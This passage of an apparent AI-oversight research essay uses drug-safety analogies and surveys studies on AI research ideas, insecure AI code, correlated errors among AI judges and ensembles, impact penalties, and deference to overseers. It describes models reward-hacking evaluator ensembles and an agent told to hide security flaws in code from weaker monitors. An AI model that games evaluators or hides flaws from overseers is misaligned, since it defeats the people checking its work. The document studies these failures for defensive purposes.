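Original drugs may also get closer attention after approval, which would reveal more of their harms. Păcurariu, Hoeve and colleagues (2017), in *Is patient exposure preapproval and postapproval a determinant of the timing*, followed innovative drugs in Europe from 2012 to 2016. Drugs with more than 1,000 patient-years of use after approval had new safety issues at 2.44 times the rate of less-used drugs (95% interval 1.12–5.31). A patient-year is one patient taking the drug for one year. Widespread use doesn't make a drug more toxic, so much of that gap must come from detection. Similarly, the drugs for rare diseases that Doernberg and colleagues studied went much longer before their first safety action. Those drugs may be safer, or may have too few users for anyone to spot a pattern.

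Păcurariu and colleagues found that the number of people who had taken a drug before approval made no difference to the later risk, once they adjusted for the type of drug and length of treatment. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to find hidden harms with moderately larger trials, though it may only mean that even the larger trials were too small to detect rare side effects.

Counting withdrawals can also make original drugs look safer than they are, which could hide a real difference between them and imitations. Regulators are slower to withdraw a drug when patients have nothing else to take. Citeline's *Medical Advances Get More Chances When Safety Issues Arise* reports that among drugs that left the market, imitations left sooner after the first warning signs than first-in-class drugs did.

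The approval process also removes many of the worst candidates. Krieger, Li and Papanikolaou (2017), in *Developing Novel Drugs*, measured novelty by how little a candidate's chemical structure resembled existing drugs. Novel candidates were less likely to win approval. Candidates can fail because they are ineffective or because they are dangerous, so this doesn't prove that novel molecules are more harmful. But it does mean that the novel drugs in safety studies have already passed a demanding selection. Those that passed were also more effective on average than less novel drugs, and patients would lose that benefit under a rule of refusing unfamiliar drugs.

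The same drawback came up in a dispute over an earlier study. Karen Lasser and her colleagues examined 548 drugs approved in the United States from 1975 to 1999, of which 56 had been withdrawn or given a new boxed warning. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Doctors Should Prescribe Tried-and-True Over New Drugs*, they estimated that about 20% would be withdrawn or given such a warning within 25 years, and advised doctors to prefer an older drug when it works as well. Robert Temple of the FDA replied that many of the new warnings were poor reasons to avoid new drugs, since some concerned medicines already known to be toxic. In *Safety of drugs not known for years, study says*, Temple and a colleague add that older treatments don't always prove safe either, and that having alternatives is useful. The drug industry's trade group pointed out that unexpected benefits also turn up after approval,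 as they did with cholesterol drugs.

### From medicines to AI proposals

In the invented example, approved unfamiliar proposals were nearly six times as likely to be flawed as approved familiar ones. The drug studies suggest a ratio nearer two, and perhaps no difference. A review only slightly worse at catching unfamiliar flaws would produce a ratio near two, for example if one proposal in ten were flawed and the review caught 90% of familiar flaws but 82% of unfamiliar ones.

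The gap could be wider for AI proposals than these drug comparisons suggest. Even the "non-innovative" drugs in the European study were newly approved substances, so both groups were new. None of the comparisons is between an untried drug and one that has been used for fifty years, which is where the survival argument predicts the largest difference. Drug reviewers also know a lot about how human bodies react to chemicals, and they run the same tests on every candidate. An overseer judging an unfamiliar plan for a factory or a financial system may have no such tests.

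An AI that searches for high ratings may favour proposals whose harms the check doesn't cover, an effect the drug studies don't isolate. But many AI proposals will be far less dangerous than a drug, and some will be easy to inspect line by line. Direct evidence has to come from studies of AI-written ideas and code, where researchers can compare reviewers' initial judgments with the results.

Drug regulators also have ways of learning what they missed. Doctors report bad reactions, manufacturers have to pass on the reports they receive, and a patient who falls ill can usually say which pills she took. A family with solvent in its well may not know that the battery plant exists, so an overseer who hears no complaints from the town can't conclude that the water is clean.

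## What happens when AI proposals are carried out or fully reviewed

Flaws in a research idea or a piece of code are easier to trace than a side effect such as solvent contamination in a well, because someone can run the experiment, and an expert can read the code closely or attack it. Researchers can therefore judge an AI's proposal on its visible merit, judge it again more thoroughly, and compare the results to measure what the first check missed.

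### Research ideas before and after execution

A group at Stanford University had experts rate research ideas about prompting language models, and the experts rated an AI's ideas as more novel than people's without knowing which were which. In a follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers each carry out one randomly assigned idea, 24 from the AI and 19 from people. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each running the experiments and writing a short paper. Expert reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, scored the results.

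The AI ideas came from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the agent generated 4,000 rough ideas on each topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) points out that each human researcher contributed only one idea. The experts were therefore comparing the top-ranked of many AI ideas with single human attempts.

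| Score out of 10 | AI, before | AI, after | Change | Human, before | Human, after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.76 | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures, and each difference was statistically significant. The AI ideas also ended up with lower scores than the human ideas, but with only 43 projects, those final differences could be due to chance. On the reviewers' overall scale, 5 meant just below the standard of a major AI conference and 3 meant a clear rejection. The average AI idea fell most of the way from 5 to 3, and the average human idea also ended up below the conference standard.

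Poor execution doesn't seem to explain the result. Reviewers found that both groups of papers followed the original ideas about equally closely, and gave their code the same average score. Researchers did spend less time on the AI ideas (94 hours, against 113 for the human ideas). Six of the AI ideas also included human evaluation, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. Excluding those six didn't change the conclusions.

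The reviewers' comments suggest a better explanation. Those who reviewed only the ideas often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that an idea would make a solid paper "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough". Almost all of those who reviewed the executed projects considered the actual results. They also noticed missing comparisons, heavy computing requirements and methods that wouldn't generalise, which reviewers of the ideas had almost entirely overlooked.

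Much of what the first reviewers missed was that the promised benefit, effectiveness, would not appear. The computing costs are closer to a hidden side effect. The study therefore shows that experts can badly overrate an AI's written proposals, but it provides less evidence about harms to anyone outside the project.

### Whether novelty explains the fall

As a group, the AI ideas were rated more novel than the human ideas and lost more of their score. But the groups also differed in other ways, including how their ideas were selected. It would be better to test whether, within each group, the ideas rated most novel lost the most effectiveness, but Si and colleagues don't report this.

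For AI ideas, the correlation between the initial rating and the later score on the same measure was −0.02 for novelty, 0.17 for effectiveness, −0.09 for overall quality and −0.32 for excitement. For human ideas, the correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.21. These figures are rough because there were so few ideas, and disagreement among reviewers would weaken any correlation. Still, they give an overseer little reason to trust a high initial rating, whether the idea came from an AI or a human.

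The missing test would also need to account for some reviewers being more generous than others. An idea that happened to get generous reviewers would probably score high on both novelty and effectiveness, then lose points later even if novelty had no effect. Researchers could avoid this by having one set of reviewers rate novelty and using another set to measure the fall in effectiveness.

One possible explanation that doesn't involve novelty is the search process. If the AI's ranking favoured ideas that sound impressive, and human reviewers liked the same qualities, the tournament winners would tend to be overrated, which would be another example of the optimizer's curse. To test this, researchers would need to execute a random sample of the AI's 4,000 ideas alongside the winners.

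"Novel" can also describe something quite modest, such as an idea that connects separate lines of work. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) gave nine models summaries of the earlier work behind each of 11,683 published papers and asked for a new idea. Between 47% and 64% of the models' ideas aimed to make such connections, compared with 12% of the ideas in the papers. Nobody carried out any of the ideas, and an AI sorted them into categories, although its labels agreed well with human judgements on a sample.

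The ideas in the Stanford study were also simple enough for one researcher to carry out in about a hundred hours, so the fall in their scores is no evidence about proposals that humans can't understand.

### Ideas that AI agents test themselves

Nobody seems to have repeated the full Stanford experiment with a 2026 model. Repeating it would take thousands of hours of expert work, although AI agents can now do much of the execution. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* describes a system that implements ideas for training language models and runs the experiments. An evolutionary search guided by the results found methods that beat standard baselines within ten rounds, but the models' improvement often levelled off early. Reinforcement learning on the same kind of feedback raised the average quality of ideas but not that of the best ones, because the models converged on simple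 ideas.

*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) acknowledges that the ideas that work best in its small-scale automated experiments may not work at a larger scale or on other data, and that its system rewards only effectiveness. An overseer who sees a strong result from such a system knows more than the first Stanford reviewers did, but mostly about the idea's benefits.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared how well AI models and human experts design experiments. Both proposed experiments for eight problems in AI research, and a separate AI agent carried them out, with up to 40 hours on one powerful chip for each attempt. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing time as the best human attempts to reach the same score (a ratio of 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15–4.37).

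Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI classify 540 of the models' final submissions by originality:

- *Tuned* submissions followed an existing recipe.
- *Composed* submissions combined known parts in a new way.
- *Modified* submissions changed the structure of at least one part.
- *Invented* submissions had at least one new part.

None of the 540 counted as invented. Tuned submissions were the majority in runs that reached less than half the experts' efficiency, and composed submissions were the majority in better runs. Within this narrow range, more original proposals tended to go with better results. Originality may not have caused the success, since stronger models may produce work that is both better and more original. But the pattern doesn't fit a simple rule that new ideas disappoint. The human experts didn't invent new parts either. Of their submissions, 72% were composed and 8% were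 modified.

These tasks were deliberately easy to check, and the models saw a score after each experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn also tried hiding the scoring method on four of the tasks, and the efficiency of the earlier Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times, although four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop. The scores measured how well a proposal did its job and left out side effects.

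### Code changes that pass their tests

Automated tests are often the first check on AI-written software, but they may cover only part of what a project needs. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared these tests with human review in March 2026. Four maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written for three open-source projects. The changes were attempts to fix real problems from SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark for coding agents. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

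The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR adjusted the AI results for this strictness. If the maintainers approved 34% of a model's changes, for example, its adjusted approval rate was 50%. On average, the models' adjusted approval rates were 24.2 percentage points below their scores on the automated tests. Without the adjustment, the difference was 34.9 points.

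The low approval rate for human changes shows that the fuller review was an imperfect measure of quality. The maintainers rated about 85% of the human changes as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable, so some rejections probably reflected personal standards. But the results were very similar when METR counted every AI change above that 80% mark as a success, which means that strict standards for the last details don't explain the gap.

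The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting changes that had passed the tests. Some changes didn't properly fix the reported problem, so passing the tests had suggested a benefit that wasn't there. Some had the side effect of breaking other code. Others were of poor quality, for example because they were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. This may do no immediate harm, but it can leave more work for whoever maintains the code later.

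Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a change after review. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of satisfying the maintainers. Better instructions might fix many of the problems. The maintainers also worked without their usual automatic checks, and they may have recognised some of the human changes. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so more recent models may do better.

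From older models to newer ones, approval rates also rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, which might mean that hidden problems grow as AI improves. METR considers the evidence weak. When it included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points and was no longer statistically significant.

These were mostly routine repairs. The human-written fixes changed about 17 lines on average, and the maintainers could judge the AI versions without learning anything new. So tests can miss a lot even when a proposal is ordinary and well within human ability.

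### Code that works but isn't secure

A security flaw can be a clearer example of a hidden side effect, because the program may still do everything its user asked. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) built 450 programming tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities. Agents had to fill in part of a file, write whole files or rebuild a larger section of a project. The instructions described what the code should do but never mentioned security. Hidden tests checked whether the code worked and whether a known kind of attack succeeded against it.

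Six agents running on 2026 models produced working code in 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks, but code that was both working and secure in only 16.4% to 25.1%. Claude Fable 5 had the best combined result.

In one task, the model Kimi K3 had to rebuild a feature for importing archive files. It wrote 207 lines of code, tested its work, fixed a bug it found and added more checks. The code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests. Kimi K3 had used the default setting of a standard file reader, which carries out certain instructions hidden in an uploaded file. Two other models used the reader's safe setting and passed every test.

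Wu and colleagues then repeated the tasks with four of the models, adding one sentence that asked for secure code:

| Model | Works | Works and is secure | Works, with reminder | Works and is secure, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 87.6% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 91.8% | 37.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 87.6% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 70.4% | 19.1% |

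Three of the models could evidently write much safer code than they did without a reminder. The reminder helped least with flaws that depend on how people will use the program. Without it, the six models together avoided memory errors in 34.3% of the relevant tasks, but avoided revealing private information in only 0.7%. A programmer can prevent many memory errors by adding a check to the code, but to protect private data she has to work out who should see it, which the instructions didn't specify. Even with the reminder, success rates on the privacy tasks remained among the lowest.

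Each task came from a flaw that had already occurred in real software, and the team favoured difficult cases, so these percentages don't describe AI-written code in general. No human programmers took the test for comparison. Several of the researchers also work for Alibaba, whose Qwen model helped write the tests and was one of the models they evaluated, although it finished in the middle of the group.

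The team's security experts examined 120 failures and found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 often reproduced a project's original code from memory, including its vulnerability. Every model also wrote secure, working code at least as often when it rebuilt a larger section as when it filled a gap in existing code. Wu and colleagues suggest that the surrounding code may lead an agent to repeat the old design. In these cases, a less familiar solution might have been safer.

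The gap between working code and secure code is smaller on smaller tasks. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models from seven families on 119 tasks, each requiring a single function. Among the newest flagship models, the share of attempts that worked but were insecure ranged from 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the larger benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol's share was 64%. How much harm a functional test misses therefore depends heavily on the task, even with the same model. *DualGauge* (2025), which covers 307 other tasks, also found that models and coding agents struggled to write code that was both correct and secure.

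Santos de Moura and colleagues found that the newest models in every family wrote secure, working code more often than the oldest ones, but no family closed the gap between working code and secure, working code. Google's flagship models wrote working code in 69% of attempts in the first generation and 94% in the newest. The share of attempts that produced secure, working code rose by about as many percentage points, so the share that worked but were insecure barely changed. Because more of the code worked, the insecure share of working code fell from roughly 44% to 30%. Someone who ran only the functional tests would have accepted a smaller proportion of insecure programs from the newer model, but still many of them.

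Some new flaws came with more elaborate solutions. In one task, earlier models searched for the user's text exactly as typed. The newest flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek treated it as a regular expression, a more powerful kind of search pattern. An attacker could then tie up the computer by supplying a particular combination of pattern and text.

Safer tools prevented other flaws without relying on the model to detect the danger. In tasks that involved checking a digital signature, 73% of working programs written in Go were insecure, typically because they let the sender choose among several signing methods. In Python, only 4% were insecure, because the library does not run until the programmer specifies a method.

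## Whether the safeguards miss what the overseer misses

The Python library that requires a signing method prevents a flaw even if the programmer has never heard of that flaw. Most safeguards depend more on what someone knows. If neither the overseer nor an AI critic knows about a kind of harm, adding the critic doesn't help catch it. A safeguard's value depends on how many of the overseer's misses it catches, and a low error rate doesn't guarantee that it catches any.

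### Five reviewers

Suppose five reviewers examine every proposal, and the overseer looks into any flaw that at least one of them reports. Each reviewer misses a given flaw 40% of the time. If their misses are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.4⁵, or about 1%.

Now suppose that 30% of flaws are of a kind that none of the five reviewers can see. If each reviewer also misses one in seven of the other flaws, each still misses 40% overall. All five will very rarely miss the same one of those other flaws, but they will always miss the 30%. The panel therefore misses about 30% of flaws, and so would a panel of a hundred reviewers with the same blind spot.

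The reviewers' individual records look the same whether or not they share a blind spot. The overseer can learn more by planting flaws and comparing reviewers in pairs. Two independent reviewers would miss the same 16% of flaws, while two with the shared blind spot would miss the same 31%. But comparing pairs isn't conclusive, because *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) proves that the failure rates of pairs don't determine how often a whole group fails. For example, if three reviewers each miss 40% of flaws and every pair misses 20% together, the share missed by all three could be anywhere from 0% to 20%.

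### Whether language models make the same mistakes

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures how similar different language models' mistakes are. Two accurate models will often agree just because both are right, so the measure counts only agreement beyond what their accuracy would produce. It also treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes.

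Goel and colleagues also had nine AI judges mark the answers of 39 models without an answer key. Even after accounting for accuracy, they found that judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama-3.1-70B scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) explains that this can happen because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer itself.

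On one leaderboard that Kim and colleagues studied, when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Chance is a low standard because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even independent reviewers would agree on them more often than that. Both studies also relied mostly on multiple-choice questions, and neither established why better models share more mistakes.

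More recent models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked AI judges which of two answers was better and measured the correlation ρ between their errors. They convert this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges. By this formula, the five reviewers with the shared blind spot are equivalent to 1.4 independent ones. The results below come from 400 pairs of answers.

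| Panel | Average accuracy of a judge | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three leading models come from different companies, yet they were all wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. Adding weaker models made the panel's errors more independent but didn't make its votes more accurate than those of the leading three. On a second set of questions, about safety, the mixed panel was more accurate, scoring 71.3% against the leading three's 68.0%.

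Unanimous agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, but independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The models all gave the same answer to 319 questions, and 29 of those answers were wrong. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer and deliberately included questions on which people disagree, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings.

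Predicting a side effect is more like forecasting than answering a quiz. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research. A surprising event can also make independent forecasters wrong in the same direction.

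The overlap is not complete, however. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model (90.5%). But at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. When only one model is right, a majority vote discards its answer, but an overseer who investigates every objection can still use it. She will also have to investigate false alarms. If each of five reviewers wrongly objects to 10% of sound proposals, independently of the others, 41% of sound proposals will draw at least one objection. This approach is therefore practical only if she can check objections quickly.

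### When an ensemble agrees about something unfamiliar

Developers have long hoped that several evaluating models would be harder to fool than one. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of this idea using reward models, which learn from human comparisons to score a language model's answers. In one task, either a single reward model or an ensemble of five picked the best of up to 64 summaries, and a larger reward model compared the pick with an ordinary summary. The larger model preferred the single model's pick 85.3% of the time. It preferred the ensemble's pick 87.3% of the time when the five models shared their initial training and differed only in the final stage, and 90% of the time when they had been trained separately from the start.

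The gains had a limit. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained language models to score well with these ensembles, they learned habits that all five ensemble members rewarded. About half of an assistant's answers were lists, compared with roughly 8% in the human data. Summaries doubled in length when the goal was quality. When the goal was factual accuracy, they became short and left out numbers, which reduced the chances of error.

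Those reward models were small by today's standards, but later work has found the same weakness. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems using the combined judgement of several evaluators. Accuracy rose at first, then fell while the evaluators' scores kept rising, because the model had found patterns of bad reasoning that most evaluators accepted. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains mathematically how ensembles reduce this kind of exploitation by averaging scores, which can bring the result closer to the true value. But averaging can remove only errors that differ between evaluators.

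Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much a shared error matters when an AI searches for a high score. Suppose each of J judges makes errors with standard deviation σ, and any two judges' errors have correlation ρ. The variance of their average error is

v = σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

If the errors are no more prone to extremes than a bell curve, the best-scoring of K candidates is overrated on average by at most

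√(2v ln K)

apart from any error that affects all candidates equally. With σ = 1 and 10,000 candidates, this limit is 4.3 for one judge. A hundred independent judges bring it down to 0.4, but a hundred judges with a correlation of 0.5 bring it down only to about 3.0.

The judges' scores can't reveal a shared error either. If five judges all rate a solvent 8 out of 10, its true value may be 8, or it may be 3 with every judge overrating it by 5. Afrin and Shihab prove that telling these cases apart requires outside evidence or further assumptions. A stronger AI judge is an imperfect source of such evidence, because its mistakes look like errors shared by the others. Afrin and Shihab recommend using two sources of evidence that work in different ways, such as an exact test and a separate judge.

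Disagreement between models can still be a useful warning. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models which performed equally well on ordinary answers often diverged on unusual ones. But models can also agree on a case that their training data doesn't cover. Suppose five models learn from records in which solvents that evaporate quickly did no harm, and their limits for a safe evaporation time are 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 hours. A solvent that evaporates in 10.5 hours splits the panel. A new one that evaporates in a minute is well within every limit, so all five classify it as safe with high confidence. If its vapour damages the ozone layer, the panel gives no warning, because nothing in the records connects evaporation with ozone. The models differ only in where they set the limit, and all of them use evaporation time to predict safety.

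Eisenstein and colleagues explain their results similarly. An ensemble's uncertainty estimates tend to be high for cases near the dividing line but too low for cases far from its training data. The researchers suggest methods that measure the distance from that data directly.

### Four proposals

Different kinds of safeguard may have fewer blind spots in common than different language models do. Suppose an AI makes four proposals for a battery factory, and the overseer working alone would approve them all:

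- *A standard filter* (familiar and good). Many plants use it, and it works.
- *A common degreaser* (familiar and harmful). Many plants use it, but it seeps into wells over decades. Published research describes how it moves through soil, though the overseer hasn't read it.
- *A new electrode* (unfamiliar and good). Nobody has tried it, and it would make batteries cheap enough to transform the region's power supply.
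- *A new solvent* (unfamiliar, with a hidden cost). Nobody has tried it, and within months it breaks down in soil into a poison that no chemist has predicted.

In the table, each safeguard works reasonably well on its own terms, and the familiarity rule refuses anything nobody has tried.

| Safeguard | Filter | Degreaser | Electrode | Solvent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted oversight | Approves | Rejects | Approves | Approves (wrong) |
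| Impact penalty | Approves | Rejects | Rejects (wrong) | Approves (wrong) |
| Familiarity rule | Approves | Approves (wrong) | Rejects (wrong) | Rejects |
| Small trial | Approves | Approves (wrong) | Approves | Rejects |

Assisted oversight catches the degreaser because a critic can find the research and show it to the overseer, but there is no research on the solvent for a critic to cite. The impact penalty also catches the degreaser, because it is based on a prediction of where the degreaser will go. It misses the solvent, because no damage is predicted. It also blocks the electrode, because a large improvement is still a large change. The familiarity rule allows the degreaser and rules out the solvent and the electrode, since both are untried. A trial of a year or two is too short to reveal the degreaser's harm, but tests of wells near the pilot plant reveal the solvent's.

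Here, assisted oversight and a small trial together stop both harmful options and allow the electrode. Oversight rejects the degreaser, and the trial rejects the solvent. Three other pairs also stop both harmful options but lose the electrode: an impact penalty with a trial, a familiarity rule with assisted oversight, and a familiarity rule with an impact penalty. But assisted oversight and an impact penalty both approve the solvent, because both need a person or model to predict the harm. A familiarity rule and a trial both approve the degreaser, because each relies on experience too short or too poorly recorded to show the harm.

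These results depend on the details. If the solvent took decades to do harm, the trial would miss the harm, and only the familiarity rule would stop the solvent. If nobody had studied how the degreaser moves through soil, it would pass all four safeguards, as Freon would have by 1950.

Using the same language model for every safeguard can also undo the benefit of combining them. If one model writes the critiques, predicts the impact and lists the substances to look for in the wells, a poison it can't identify will escape all three, and the trial won't detect the poison because nobody tests for it. Broader measurements, such as keeping fish in the well water and watching whether they die, would help because they can detect a poison that nobody has identified.

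### An impact penalty from a model that doesn't understand the option

An impact penalty depends on the AI's own predictions. *Low impact agency* (2023) points out that the AI calculates both the baseline and an action's departure from it using its model of the world, which is always imperfect. The same action can have a small calculated impact under today's model and a huge one after the AI learns more chemistry.

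Whether the AI chooses an unfamiliar option depends on how it treats its uncertainty. Suppose it has ten equally plausible models of the world. A familiar solvent has a benefit of 5, and all ten models give it a penalty of 2. A new solvent has a benefit of 8. Nine models give it no penalty, but the tenth gives it a penalty of 40.

If the AI uses the average penalty, the new solvent scores 8 − 4 = 4 and beats the familiar one, which scores 3. If it uses the worst penalty, the new solvent scores 8 − 40 = −32 and loses. The second version behaves like a familiarity rule, as worst-case planning often does. But if all ten models lack the relevant chemistry, they all predict a penalty of zero, and the new solvent scores 8 either way. A rule that checks whether anyone has used the solvent before would still flag it.

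Exempting unfamiliar options with a low predicted impact from that rule would remove its protection where the prediction is least reliable, because the AI may predict a low impact only because it doesn't know the option's effects. A better exemption would rely on limits that hold even if the AI's predictions are wrong. Ten litres of solvent in a sealed tank can do only limited damage, whatever its chemistry. That reasoning fails for anything that can multiply, such as an engineered microbe.

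A coding experiment by Overman and Bayati gives some idea of how a penalty performs when the overseers it relies on know little. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three fixes for each of 300 software problems. In about half the cases, the researchers told it to hide a security flaw in the most thorough fix. Ten overseers running on the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 saw each fix with four random files from the project, then scored it. The least thorough fix served as the baseline.

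| Rule | Fixes with a planted flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the least thorough fix | 0% | 12.0% |
| Penalty, with a target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Always the most thorough fix | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method met its target, but the overseers' scores seem to have contributed little. A rule that ignored them, choosing the most thorough fix at random 9% of the time and the least thorough fix otherwise, would also have accepted about 5% flawed fixes and solved about 13.5% of the problems. The advantage over random choice is similarly small at the other targets. The method could control the rate of flaws mainly because the researchers had planted them and could report each one it let through, which nobody can do for a hidden side effect.

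Overman and Bayati also calculate how strong the penalty has to be when overseers barely react to harm. If a harmful action offers at most B more benefit than the baseline, and the overseers' scores for the two differ by at least κ in total, a penalty weight of B/κ is enough to stop it. With B = 8 and κ = 2, the weight is 4. If κ is only 0.02, the weight is 400, and a harmless action that changes the scores by 0.05 loses 20 points.

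### Deferring to an overseer who can't judge

Instead of taking an unfamiliar action, a cautious agent often asks a person. Cohen and Hutter's agent can hand the decision to a mentor. If that mentor is the overseer who would have reviewed the action anyway, asking her may add no protection. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that 10 of every 100 unfamiliar proposals are seriously flawed and the overseer catches 40% of the flawed ones. An agent that refuses all 100 prevents the harm but loses 90 good options. An agent that refers all 100 to her gets approval for the 90 good ones and 6 flawed ones, the same result as if it had not been cautious.

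Asking the overseer can also spread a mistake. If the overseer mistakenly approves an option and nothing visibly goes wrong, the agent then has experience with that option and may take many similar actions without asking again.

Bowkis and colleagues expect overseers to face harder questions as AI agents take over more safety research. At a late stage, agents would make most of the difficult judgements, and people would judge the work much as a funding body judges research it has funded. People might be unable to follow some of the agents' arguments. Consulting more AI agents may not help much, since agents that share weights and training data are likely to share errors.

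Referring a decision to the overseer is more useful if she can answer "I can't tell" as well as yes or no. She could then separate proposals she found nothing wrong with from those she couldn't judge, and send the latter to outside specialists or a contained trial. In the example, if she recognised that she couldn't judge five of the six harmful options, she would approve only the sixth outright. But she has to notice the gap in her own understanding, and James Lovelock would have confidently said yes if an agent had asked him about CFCs in 1973.
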